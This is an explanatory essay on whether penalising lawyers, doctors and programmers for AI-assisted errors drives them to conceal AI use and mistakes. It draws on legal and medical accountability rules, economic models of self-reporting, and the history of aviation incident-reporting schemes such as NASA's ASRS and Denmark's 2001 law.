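# Whether punishing users for AI errors drives concealment of AI use and hides incidents

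## Who is blamed when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong

When a lawyer, doctor or programmer relies on an artificial intelligence (AI) tool and the result is wrong, the penalty usually falls on the person who approved the work. Judges, licensing bodies and employers impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to a fine or the loss of a job. These penalties may make people more careful, but they may also give people a reason to keep quiet about the mistake or about having used AI. Hospitals, courts and regulators would then know less than they think about how often AI fails in ordinary use.

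### The signer answers for the work

Most professions had a rule about who is responsible for errors long before chatbots. In United States federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing. By filing it, the lawyer certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports the argument. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, calls the signature a significant act and observes that lawyers often sign without considering what it commits them to. The lawyer who signs and files a document is responsible for its content whichever tool wrote the draft, as Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). Judges have already sanctioned lawyers whose briefs cited cases that a chatbot made up.

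Doctors also remain responsible for all their clinical decisions under the Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026). The guidance says they should check AI output "as far as is reasonably practicable" and write in the patient's notes where AI influenced a decision.

Programmers who contribute to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, vouch for each change with a "Signed-off-by" line. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel documentation, bars AI agents from adding that line and requires a human to review all the AI-generated code, sign, and take full responsibility. According to the version 7.0 documentation, contributions should also include an "Assisted-by" tag that names the AI tool.

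So the doctor and the programmer must each get the work right and tell those entitled to know that AI had a part in it. They can break one duty while keeping the other, and breaking the second is hidden use.

Formal punishment is still rare in some of these fields. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, received eight complaints in 2025 about doctors' alleged misuse of AI and investigated two of them, according to the health-service journal HSJ (2026). It received six more in the first half of 2026. British doctors who fear punishment for an AI error have probably not seen a colleague punished for one.

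### The moral crumple zone

Under the signer's rule, a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, while the technology appears sound. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and within two weeks a front-page headline attributed the accident to human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full throughout.

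Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to a crew whose junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 had not malfunctioned, which left only the crew to blame.

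Elish does not think the operator is blamed in every case. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and by the time the story reached the press, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software. Elish also writes about public perception of blame, not legal liability. She grants that holding humans accountable is reasonable, since nobody can hold a machine to account in the same way.

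More recent writers have applied the idea to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who is blamed for failing to catch a medical chatbot's bad advice. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* describes doctors whose role is reduced to a "sense check" on the machine while they remain fully legally accountable.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people blame a human more for a mistake when the human works with an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member bank lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with nothing to show which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, they rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was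 an AI than when it was another person. The effect held even when participants imagined themselves as the human. They seemed to reason that the AI had less freedom to act otherwise.

Earlier studies cited by Nyilasy and colleagues found that people blamed an algorithm more than a human for the same error, so the result may depend on presenting the human and the algorithm as a team. The scenarios were also imagined, and rating responsibility on a slider differs from imposing a sanction.

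### The case for holding the signer responsible

The opposing view is that a professional who can check the output should answer for it. Restrepo and colleagues argue that invented citations are a foreseeable result of how language models work, so a lawyer cannot claim to be surprised by them. They add that a long run of correct text builds the reader's trust just before a fabrication appears, and they conclude that lawyers must verify every citation. This buildup of trust also helps explain why careful people miss errors, so it gives the other side some support.

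*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) assigns humans all responsibility for an organisation's results, including those AI helped to produce, provided that these humans have both discretion and something to lose. People in a moral crumple zone don't meet this condition, because they have something to lose but no discretion.

That condition narrows the disagreement considerably. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, but a doctor using a system that recommends diabetes treatment may have no way to discover that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives a similar example of an operator who is blamed for approving a triage category without any way to check it. Punishment probably works differently in the two situations. A threatened signer who can easily check the output can do so, while one who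 has no way to check can only avoid the tool, accept the risk or resort to concealment.

British health policy has not settled who is responsible when AI-assisted care goes wrong. The *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* (2026) from the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, covers 761 responses to a national commission on AI in healthcare. Respondents broadly agreed that accountability should not rest on one person or institution, but disagreed over whether the clinician, the healthcare provider or the manufacturer should be liable for harm. One charity wanted liability rules that do not create "excessive fear among clinicians". The commission published its recommendations in September 2026, and HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* lists shared responsibility among them. The government had yet to respond.

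### Judgments that nobody owns

Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that asking whether someone used AI misses a deeper problem, "unowned judgment", in which AI shapes an evaluation, claim or decision and no accountable person or institution is ready to stand behind it. For example, a scientist reviewing a conference paper may submit objections that a model wrote and that the scientist could not defend. The scientist is formally responsible but does not own the judgment. Conversely, a journalist may understand her article and stand behind it, but colleagues who learn that AI helped with the draft may think she is lazy and give her less credit.

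Ye argues that concealment is a reasonable response for the journalist. Everyone hides their own methods and sees only the finished work of others, so the newsroom never works out which uses are acceptable. Ye wants institutions to name the decisions that a person must be able to explain and defend, and to let people disclose AI help without automatically losing credit.

This position paper uses two illustrative cases to show how such hiding could arise, but it does not show how common it is. Because the journalist has made no mistake, abolishing all sanctions for AI errors would not remove her reason to hide her use of AI.

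### The claim, in four links

The worry about punishment is really a chain of four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Punishment raises the cost to a signer when someone finds an AI error in the work.
2. Signers respond by hiding their use of AI, or by hiding the error.
3. Fewer AI incidents then reach the records of employers, regulators and researchers.
4. People who rely on those records misjudge how often AI fails.

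Punishing people for AI errors may not lead them to conceal anything, and concealment may not keep the errors out of the record. People who sign AI-assisted work may not expect anyone to notice an error, or may expect a worse penalty for hiding it. If they do hide one, it may still enter the record because an opposing lawyer looks up the citation. Even if fewer errors are recorded, AI need not look safer than it is. The failure rate is errors divided by uses, and hiding AI use lowers the recorded number of uses, while hiding errors lowers the recorded number of errors.

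Workers who face punishment for AI errors can also respond by checking the output more, instead of hiding their AI use. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, found that workers felt the need to verify AI output especially when the work had external accountability. A sales and marketing lead described researching sources even for output that looked right, so they could defend it.

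Punishment may also lead people to use AI less, rather than hide their use. Members of the UK's National AI Commission agreed that uncertainty about liability was a significant obstacle to adopting AI in healthcare, although being unsure who is liable is not quite the same as facing a harsh penalty.

Sanctions can reduce the number of recorded incidents without causing concealment, so a lower count alone isn't enough to establish that staff are hiding errors. If a hospital introduces sanctions and its reports of AI errors fall by half, staff may be catching errors earlier, they may have stopped using the tool, or they may be covering up.

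### Three penalties and three things to hide

People who talk about "punishing AI errors" often run together penalties with quite different effects.

A penalty for using AI applies even to sound work. In 2026, for example, the machine-learning conference ICML rejected hundreds of submissions after finding signs of AI in reviews written under a rule that prohibited its use. As Ye points out, detecting AI use does little to show whether the reviewer could defend the review. The journalist's loss of credit is an informal penalty of the same kind.

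People can be penalized for using AI, for the error itself, or for hiding what happened. A penalty for the error applies to the wrong dose or the false citation, whatever tool produced it. Restrepo and colleagues read the sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of invented citations, as punishing the lawyers for continuing to vouch for the cases after the court had questioned them, not for first using ChatGPT. Penalties for use or error give people something to hide, while a penalty for hiding makes concealment riskier if there is a fair chance of discovery.

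People also hide different things. They can conceal the use of AI, as the journalist does. They can conceal the error, as a doctor would by quietly correcting a wrong dose in an AI-drafted note after the patient had received it. Or they can admit the error but misstate its cause, as a senior lawyer in Massachusetts did when trying to blame interns for citations that AI had invented. Below, "hidden error" means either silence about a known mistake or a false account of its cause. Silence keeps the incident out of the record. If the cause is misstated, the error is still recorded but not attributed to AI, so the total number of errors is right and the number attributed to AI is too low.

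### Rules for reporting errors

Whether a signer who finds an error gains anything by reporting it depends on the rule in force.

- Under a punitive rule, an error brings a sanction whether or not the person reports it.
- Under blame-free reporting, a person who reports an honest error faces no sanction for it. Aviation has something close to this, since regulators give pilots limited immunity for reporting their own mistakes.
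- A just culture sits between the two: it protects honest error and still punishes recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing.

Under the General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, doctors are responsible for the decisions they take with AI. They must also report adverse incidents involving software that put a patient at risk or could have done so. A doctor who has accepted a bad AI recommendation must therefore report an incident in which her own judgment is in question. The Council sets this duty and also handles complaints against her.

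### What each kind of evidence can test

A direct test would randomly vary the punishment for an AI error and count how many people hide their errors. Few studies do this, partly because successfully hidden errors are hard to count. Most of the evidence therefore covers only one or two links in the chain from punishment to concealed AI use to hidden incidents.

Theories of law enforcement predict when a rational person will conceal an offence, given the penalty and the odds of discovery, but they include no observations of people using AI. Aviation and medicine have changed the penalty for reporting errors and tracked the number of reports. This is close to a test of whether punishment leads to concealment, but most of those errors had nothing to do with AI. Experiments on disclosure measure what people lose by admitting they used AI, and the results may not apply to penalties for errors.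 Experiments on accountability measure whether blame makes people check for errors, which is mainly evidence about an alternative to concealment.

Researchers can survey people about whether and why they hide their use of AI, but some of those who hide it from an employer will also hide it from a pollster. Looking for traces of AI in published text or code avoids that problem, but a trace does not reveal a motive and seldom reveals an error. Court files come closest to showing the whole sequence, from the invented citation to the false explanation given to the judge, but they cover only people who were caught.

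## What theories of punishment predict about hiding and reporting

Economists who study law enforcement treat concealment as a choice in which people weigh the penalty for owning up against the penalty for being caught, allowing for the chance that nobody will find out. The classic models are about polluters, drivers and companies with dishonest staff, and a frightened junior doctor at the end of a shift may calculate less carefully than the people in those models. But the models help to separate a penalty's effect on hiding from its effect on how careful people are.

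### When reporting pays

Suppose a signer finds, after the work has gone out, that an AI tool put a mistake in it. Reporting the mistake costs *r*. Hiding it costs *h*, but only if somebody else discovers it, which happens with probability *q*. On average, then, hiding costs *q* × *h*, and a signer who cares about nothing but penalties reports when

*r* < *q* × *h*.

If both penalties are 10 and one hidden mistake in five comes to light (*q* = 0.2), the signer faces a penalty of 10 for reporting and an average penalty of 2 for hiding, so the signer hides.

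A manager who wants fewer mistakes might multiply both penalties by five. The expected penalty is then 50 for reporting and 10 for hiding, so the gap in favour of hiding grows from 8 to 40. Alternatively, the manager could leave the penalty for a hidden mistake at 10 and cut the penalty for a reported one to just under 2, or raise only the penalty for hiding.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | Signer's choice |
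|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties 10 | 10 | 2 | Hide |
| Both penalties 50 | 50 | 10 | Hide |
| 1.9 if reported, 10 if hidden | 1.9 | 2 | Report |
| 10 if reported, 60 if hidden | 10 | 12 | Report |

The first two rows are punitive rules, in which *r* equals *h*. Under such a rule, better detection alone never makes reporting the better choice for the signer. Even if 99 in 100 hidden mistakes came to light, the expected penalty would be 9.9 for hiding and 10 for reporting. To prefer reporting, the signer needs a self-report discount, which is the amount by which *r* is lower than *h*. As a share of *h*, the discount must be larger than the chance that a hidden mistake stays hidden. If four in five stay hidden, the discount must be more than 80%.

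The fivefold increase doesn't change this signer's decision, because she was already hiding. It matters for people who have their own reasons to be honest. A signer who would give up 20 to keep a clear conscience reports when the gap is 8 and hides when it is 40. So in this simple version, harsher punishment leads to more hidden errors only if many signers would report under the old penalty but not the new one, and only data can show how many would.

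The increase also gives her more reason to check her work. A purely calculating signer used to lose 2 on average from a mistake and now loses 10. If skipping a check leads to a mistake one time in ten, the check is now worth making when the effort is less than 1 to her, up from 0.2. A harsher punitive rule can therefore lead to both fewer mistakes and a stronger wish to hide the ones that remain.

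### The case for a discount

The third row of the table is an example of a general result from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In any system where an authority examines people at random and fines the offenders it finds, the authority can let anyone who confesses pay a fixed fine equal to the average fine they would face by keeping quiet, or slightly less. Offending costs the same as before, so the same people offend, but they now come forward and the authority no longer has to spend money on examining them.

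The signer's expected penalty for a mistake falls from 2 to 1.9. A check that prevents a mistake one time in ten lowers her expected penalty by 0.19 instead of 0.2, so she takes almost exactly as much care as before. Her employer now learns of every mistake she notices instead of one in five.

Kaplow and Shavell write mostly about acts that are certain to do harm, but they show that the argument also holds when people only risk causing harm and report it if it happens. Their example is a firm that takes precautions against discharging a pollutant and reports the discharges that occur anyway. Someone who signs AI-assisted work is in a similar position.

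The result is based on the assumptions that people know what they have done, know the penalties and the odds of discovery, and care only about the average penalty. Other assumptions are that an examination always reveals the truth, that the authority sets every penalty that matters, and that offenders cannot change the odds of discovery.

Some of these assumptions can be dropped. If people dislike risk, the case for the discount gets stronger, because confessing replaces a gamble with a known fine. The result also holds when examinations are sometimes wrong. Paperwork is more of a problem. Kaplow and Shavell note that an authority has to process every confession, and for minor offences this may cost more than it saves. This would be a problem for a hospital that required a form for each clumsy phrase in an AI-drafted letter.

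The discount only works if the authority keeps checking the people who report nothing. If *q* falls to 0.02, the average penalty for hiding is 0.2, and the penalty for reporting has to be lower than that. The rule is then close to blame-free reporting, and the authority gives up little deterrence by adopting it, because there was hardly any to begin with.

The right discount also shrinks as evidence builds up. Someone who confesses when the police know little should get a much larger reduction than someone who confesses late. Likewise, a lawyer who withdraws a false citation before anyone has queried it should get a large reduction. Once the judge has asked for a copy of the case, *q* is close to 1 and the court learns very little from a confession. Judges roughly follow this rule when they go easier on lawyers who promptly admit a mistake.

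Kaplow and Shavell think the discounts actually given for admitting an offence are often too small. Penalties frequently fall only modestly for people who confess, even where those who keep quiet have a good chance of escaping. They also suggest that some people underestimate the odds of discovery or don't realise they have done anything wrong, and that others know they are unusually likely to escape.

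### Covering tracks

So far *q* has been fixed, but a signer can change it, for instance by deleting a chat history or rewording a passage until it no longer sounds like a chatbot. Earlier theory, following the economist Gary Becker, favoured very high fines and few inspections, since fines cost society little and inspections cost a lot. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one when offenders can spend resources to lower their chance of getting caught.

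For example, suppose the signer can halve *q*, from 0.2 to 0.1, at a cost of 3. This lowers her expected penalty by only 1 when the penalty for a hidden mistake is 10, so she doesn't bother, but by 5 when the penalty is 50, so she does. The harsher penalty therefore halves the share of hidden mistakes that come to light. Harsh punishment leads to missing incidents more directly this way than through conscience, because it affects even people who were never going to report.

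A lower penalty for self-reporting also helps reduce efforts to avoid detection, because people who report their own offences have no reason to put resources into avoiding it. Innes (2001) counts this as a further advantage of self-reporting in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*.

Some signers are also much more likely to be caught than others. Opposing counsel may look up every citation in a brief, while nobody may ever reread a discharge summary. If the penalty is 1.9 for a reported mistake and 10 for a hidden one that is discovered, people report when their chance of being caught, *q*, is above 0.19 and keep quiet when it is lower. An employer could get people whose *q* is only 0.05 to report by cutting the penalty for reporting to just under 0.5. But then a lawyer with a 90% chance of being caught, whose expected penalty without reporting is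 9, could report and face a penalty of less than 0.5, which would leave little reason to be careful.

*Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* (Innes, 2000) concludes that when the odds of discovery differ like this, the best rule draws reports from the people at high risk, not from everybody. This would be an awkward result for AI errors, because the voluntary reports would come mainly from people whose mistakes were likely to surface anyway.

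### Not looking

All of these predictions assume that the signer has already found the mistake. A signer who never reviews AI output knows of no error to report or hide, but the mistake is still missing from the record.

The last row of the table shows how a rule can encourage this. Raising the penalty for concealment to 60 leads people to report mistakes they know about. But suppose the employer applies that penalty only to people who knew, while someone who hadn't noticed her mistake gets the ordinary penalty of 10 if it surfaces. If she doesn't recheck her work, her average penalty for a mistake is 2. If she rechecks it and finds the mistake, she reports it and her penalty is 10, so she is better off not rechecking.

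Cutting the penalty for reporting to 1.9 removes the disadvantage, but the 0.1 she gains would hardly justify the time a second look takes. This calculation leaves out the harm she could prevent by catching the mistake early, which is reason enough for many professionals to look.

Organisations face the same temptation. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) named the problem, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates it with a firm that is liable for every offence its employees commit. Without monitoring, five employees offend, and each offence has a one-in-five chance of detection. If the fine for each detected offence is *F*, the firm expects to pay *F* in total. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, partly because the government can demand the firm's records.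 The firm then expects to pay 1.5*F*, plus the cost of monitoring. A firm that wants to save money will therefore not monitor, and raising *F* makes monitoring even less attractive.

The result depends on how much monitoring reduces offences and how much it raises the chance of detection. In another of their examples, monitoring cuts the offences to two and raises the chance of detection only to one in three. The firm's expected fines then fall to two thirds of *F*, which gives it some reason to monitor, though less than is socially desirable.

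Arlen and Kraakman focus mainly on deliberate wrongdoing, but they say their general analysis extends, with some changes, to unintentional wrongs. A hospital deciding whether to audit a sample of AI-drafted notes has a similar problem if patients' lawyers could later obtain the results. Arlen and Kraakman prefer a high penalty with a large reduction for firms that monitor, investigate and report as they should. Those firms would still pay something, so they would still have a reason to prevent offences. But a court has to decide how much monitoring is enough, and firms will monitor too little if the standard is too low or waste money on monitoring if it is too high.

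### A penalty that no authority sets

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority controls every penalty. But people who admit using AI may also lose standing with colleagues or clients, as the journalist in Ye's example does, and an employer can't remove that loss by changing the rules. This loss is the disclosure penalty, *d*.

A signer who reports an AI error now loses *r* + *d*. One who hides it loses *h* + *d* if it comes out, so her expected loss is *q* × (*h* + *d*). If *h* is still 10, *q* is still 0.2, *d* is 3, and the employer adopts blame-free reporting, so that *r* is zero, she loses 3 by reporting and an average of 2.6 by hiding. She therefore hides the error, even though her employer has promised not to punish her if she reports it.

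With these figures, any disclosure penalty above 2.5 has that effect. The employer would have to pay people to report, make concealment riskier, or change what colleagues think of AI use.

The signer can also report the mistake without mentioning AI. She then bears *r*, but bears *d* only if someone later discovers that her account was false. Where colleagues look down on AI use, a generous reporting rule could therefore lead to many more error reports but few more that mention AI.

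### Disclosed and concealed AI on a platform

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, include the audience's reaction to AI in a model of an online platform such as YouTube. Creators can work without AI, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and conceal it. AI makes their work cheaper to produce, and the result may be better or worse than human work. Viewers value work less when it is labelled as AI-made, much less for some creators and hardly less for others.

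The platform requires disclosure and runs an imperfect detector. A creator caught concealing AI use pays a penalty, and viewers mark the work down further for the breach of trust. The platform chooses the penalty that brings in the most commission, which is a fixed share of the revenue from each piece of content.

Creators whose viewers dislike AI the most avoid using it, and those whose viewers hardly mind it disclose their use. Creators between these two groups are tempted to use AI and conceal it.

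The platform's best penalty depends on how good AI content is:

- When the value of AI content is low, the platform sets the penalty high enough to stop all concealment. It loses little by doing so, because the AI work it discourages wasn't worth much to viewers.
- At moderate values, a penalty that strong would also drive away AI work that viewers want. The platform settles for a weaker deterrent and tolerates some concealment.
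- When the value is high, the best penalty is zero. A penalty would push creators into labelling good work, viewers would mark it down, and the platform would lose commission.

Under the paper's formula, the fine rises in the first stage as AI content becomes more valuable and concealment more tempting. It levels off in the second stage, even as the temptation keeps growing, and drops to zero in the third. If AI saves creators a great deal of money, the platform skips the second stage and goes straight from full deterrence to none.

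The formulas give the following split for one moderate case, in which viewers who see no label value AI work 1.5 times as much as human work, AI work costs half as much to make, and the detector is right 60% of the time. The other settings come from Wu and colleagues' charts. The penalty is a share of what a creator earns from a human-made piece, and the platform's income is scaled to 100 when nobody uses AI.

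| Penalty for detected concealment | No AI | Concealed AI | Disclosed AI | Platform's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 71% | 23% | 100 |
| 31% (best for the platform) | 32% | 21% | 47% | 105 |
| 44% (just enough to end concealment) | 43% | 0% | 57% | 104 |

The penalty reduces concealment, but many of the creators who stop concealing AI also stop using it. In this case the platform would earn even more, about 107, if it had no disclosure rule and just labelled whatever its detector found. Wu and colleagues conclude that a disclosure rule benefits the platform only when the value of AI content and the money it saves creators are both moderate.

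Hospitals and courts shouldn't treat the zero penalty as a recommendation. In the model, the platform drops the penalty because it profits from concealed AI work, and the model leaves out the harm to misled viewers. It also assumes that creators whom the detector wrongly accuses can clear their names without losing anything, which favors detectors.

More importantly for AI mistakes, the model leaves out errors. In it, all AI work has the same known quality, and the platform penalises only creators who conceal their AI use. In the signer's terms, the platform raises *h* and leaves *r* unchanged, so a harsher penalty reduces concealment. A punitive rule for errors raises both, and a harsher penalty then increases the advantage of hiding over reporting.

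### Predictions to test

The models lead to several predictions that could turn out to be false:

1. If an authority cuts the penalty for reported errors and leaves the penalty for hidden ones alone, reports should rise, and people should take about as much care as before. If reports stay flat after a large cut, then either hidden errors seldom come to light or something other than the official penalty is keeping people quiet.
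2. If an authority raises the penalty for errors whether or not people report them, they should make fewer errors, report a smaller share of those they make, and put more effort into covering their tracks. A test therefore needs some independent count of the errors people actually made.
3. Voluntary reports should come mostly from people whose errors others would probably have found. Errors in work that nobody rereads should be rare in voluntary reports and turn up mainly in audits.
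4. Organisations that are liable for every error they find should audit AI output less than organisations that get credit for looking.
5. Where admitting AI use is costly in itself, people should hide it even when the work is sound, and should go on hiding it after their employer stops punishing errors. When they do report an error, they should tend to leave AI out of the explanation.
6. A penalty that falls only on concealment should increase disclosure, but it should also lead some people to give up AI. A study that counts only disclosures would miss the second group.

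## What aviation and medicine learned from changing the penalty for reporting errors

If the theory is right, people should report more errors when the penalty for reporting falls and fewer when it rises. Aviation authorities have changed that penalty in both directions since the 1960s and counted the reports that followed. Hospitals have tried similar reforms, but their counts are messier. This evidence bears on two steps in the argument, that punishment keeps people silent and that their silence leaves records missing.

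### Immunity given and taken away

In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) believed that many near midair collisions went unreported because pilots feared punishment for any rule they had broken. From January 1968 it promised to take no action against anyone involved in a near collision that somebody reported. The agency called the results successful in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968), a circular that extended the promise for a second year.

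The FAA's guarantee of immunity lapsed at the end of 1971, though under its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) the agency still asked for reports and still intended to respond with corrections instead of discipline. Reports then fell so far that the FAA abandoned the scheme, according to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980).

This is close to a direct test because the same agency kept asking for the same kind of report after immunity ended. But Eisenbraun gives no figures for the fall and relies on congressional testimony from aviation groups that were defending immunity at the time.

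Counts of reported incidents can mislead. In the early 1980s the FAA cited a falling number of near collisions as a sign that flying was still safe after the dismissal of three quarters of the country's air traffic controllers in 1981. A consumer group then obtained the raw field reports and found that many had never reached the database. The FAA had been logging reports only after an inspector investigated them, and some were never investigated. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, shows that the correction raised the total from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. The totals rose because the missing reports were added, not because pilots had become more candid.

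In 1971 the British MP Norman Tebbit asked for a trial period in which people who reported near collisions would not be disciplined. The minister refused, saying there was no evidence that the possibility of discipline deterred pilots from reporting. Tebbit answered that air traffic controllers had told him it did (Hansard, 1971). Neither man had figures on this, which the trial could have produced.

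### How NASA's reporting system works

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing 92 people. The crew had misunderstood a controller's instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and barely missed the mountain. Connell recounts in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that this airline warned its own pilots but not those at other airlines.

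The FAA responded in 1975 with a reporting programme, but it attracted few reports because pilots and controllers did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish anybody in aviation, began receiving the reports instead. The number of reports rose about tenfold, according to Eisenbraun. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* records that the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, although its designers had expected only about 2,000 a year.

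The system still works in much the same way. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, for example, can report it as follows:

1. The pilot sends a report to NASA, online or by post. Controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else who uses the airspace can do the same.
2. NASA screens the report. If it describes a crime, NASA forwards it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, it goes to the FAA and to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. In both cases the names stay on it.
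3. For any other report, NASA's analysts can contact the pilot for more detail, using an identification strip attached to the form. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the pilot as a receipt and keeps no copy.
4. The analysts delete anything else that might identify the people involved. They even disguise places, so pilots joke about the heavy traffic at "Airport ZZZ", as AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* describes.
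5. NASA passes urgent hazards to the FAA at once, without names, and publishes findings from the rest.

The FAA has promised not to ask NASA who filed a report, and a regulation bars the agency from using the reports to punish anyone except in cases of crimes or accidents.

This would not help the pilot if a controller had also seen the altitude error on radar. A waiver covers that situation. The FAA can still investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot can prove that a report went to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and must be the pilot's first on record in five years.

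In the model from the previous section, this makes the self-report discount close to 100%. Reporting brings no official penalty, because the FAA never learns who reported. Reporting also removes most of the penalty if somebody else discovers the error. A calculating pilot should therefore report even when discovery is very unlikely, as long as filling in the form takes little effort. The tradeoff is that the FAA may learn that pilots keep misreading a particular chart without learning which pilots they are.

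The ten days run from the violation, or from the date when the pilot became aware of it "or should have been aware", so a pilot who deliberately avoids noticing an error can't rely on the waiver later.

The tenfold rise in reports in 1976 is better evidence for separating the body that records errors from the one that punishes them than for any particular size of penalty. Many people in aviation credited the rise to immunity, but the FAA's own programme of 1975 had already offered to waive discipline. The main change in 1976 was that the reports went to NASA, and the pilots' and controllers' organisations, most of which had opposed the FAA's version, now urged their members to take part.

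### The price of the waiver

FAA head Langhorne Bond tried to abolish the waiver in 1979. He accepted that NASA should keep reporters anonymous, but he objected to people escaping punishment for violations that others had witnessed. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and that the immunity had prevented another 116. At least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

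Defenders of the system thought he was exaggerating. Of about 3,300 FAA enquiries to NASA in one sample, only 175 matched a report on file, and 21 of those concerned conduct that the waiver didn't cover. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, calculated that about 28% of the halted cases failed because the agency did not, or could not, ask NASA within the 45 days allowed.

The two sides compromised by keeping the waiver and narrowing it.

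| | 1976 rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Everyone involved, if anyone reports | Only the person who reports |
| Who must check or prove that a report exists | The FAA, by asking NASA | The reporter |
| Time limit for the report | 5 days, or 15 after early notice | 10 days |
| Earlier violations | No bar | Bar for five years |
| FAA investigation | Stops when a report turns up | Continues, and can end in a recorded violation |

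Reporting did not collapse. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* puts the long-run rise at from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year, and Connell gives about 38,000 a year by the early 2000s. A waiver with firm limits can still attract many reports, it seems. But Eisenbraun predicted at the time that the change might push up the count, since every person involved in an incident now had to file a separate report to be protected. Air traffic also grew. Eisenbraun also worried about people who already had a violation on their record, because they had less to gain from reporting. If they stopped reporting, the total would barely change.

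The totals also include many reports about other people, so a system can receive thousands of reports even when few people admit their own errors. Bond pointed out that observers or third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error. *Reporting culture*, published by the Finnish transport agency Traficom, describes this as a normal early stage in which people first report the faults of outsiders, and report those of their own organisation only once they have some assurance of fair treatment.

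### Denmark before and after 2001

Denmark's experience is useful because the rules there first became worse for people who reported, and then much better.

In 1997 a freedom of information request forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of its occurrence reports. Christensen, who was a director at the authority, writes in *Learning from Incidents* (2007) that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. The official penalty for an error had not changed, but publicity gave people more to lose by filing a report, as a disclosure penalty does. Airlines' anger with the authority may also have contributed to the fall.

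In 2000 the head of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on national television why his members did not report their mistakes. Parliament then voted unanimously to change the law, and the new system started in August 2001. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes the rules. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report specified events and can be fined if they do not. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline over the event, but the immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. Investigators who reveal the name of someone who filed a report can be punished.

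The employer can still retrain a controller or take them off duty for safety reasons, but not as punishment. A controller who creates a dangerous situation gets immunity only by reporting it, even if a pilot or someone else also reports it.

Advocates usually quote a figure from Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, which received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) also gives a count for losses of separation, a serious type of event in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Those reports rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Reports therefore rose 65-fold overall, but only about threefold for the one type of event that appears in both years. Most of the other reports covered things that controllers had not previously reported at all, such as equipment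 faults and small departures from procedure.

Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), the government's own account, reports that the number of flight reports from pilots rose by more than 75% under the new system. Before the law, pilots had filed these reports without protection. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to early 2007, so the increase lasted.

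A 75% rise is less impressive if it started from the low point of 1998. If reports were still at half their 1996 level when the law took effect, a 75% increase would have brought them to only about seven eighths of their level before the publicity. In that case, much of the gain from the law only reversed the earlier decline.

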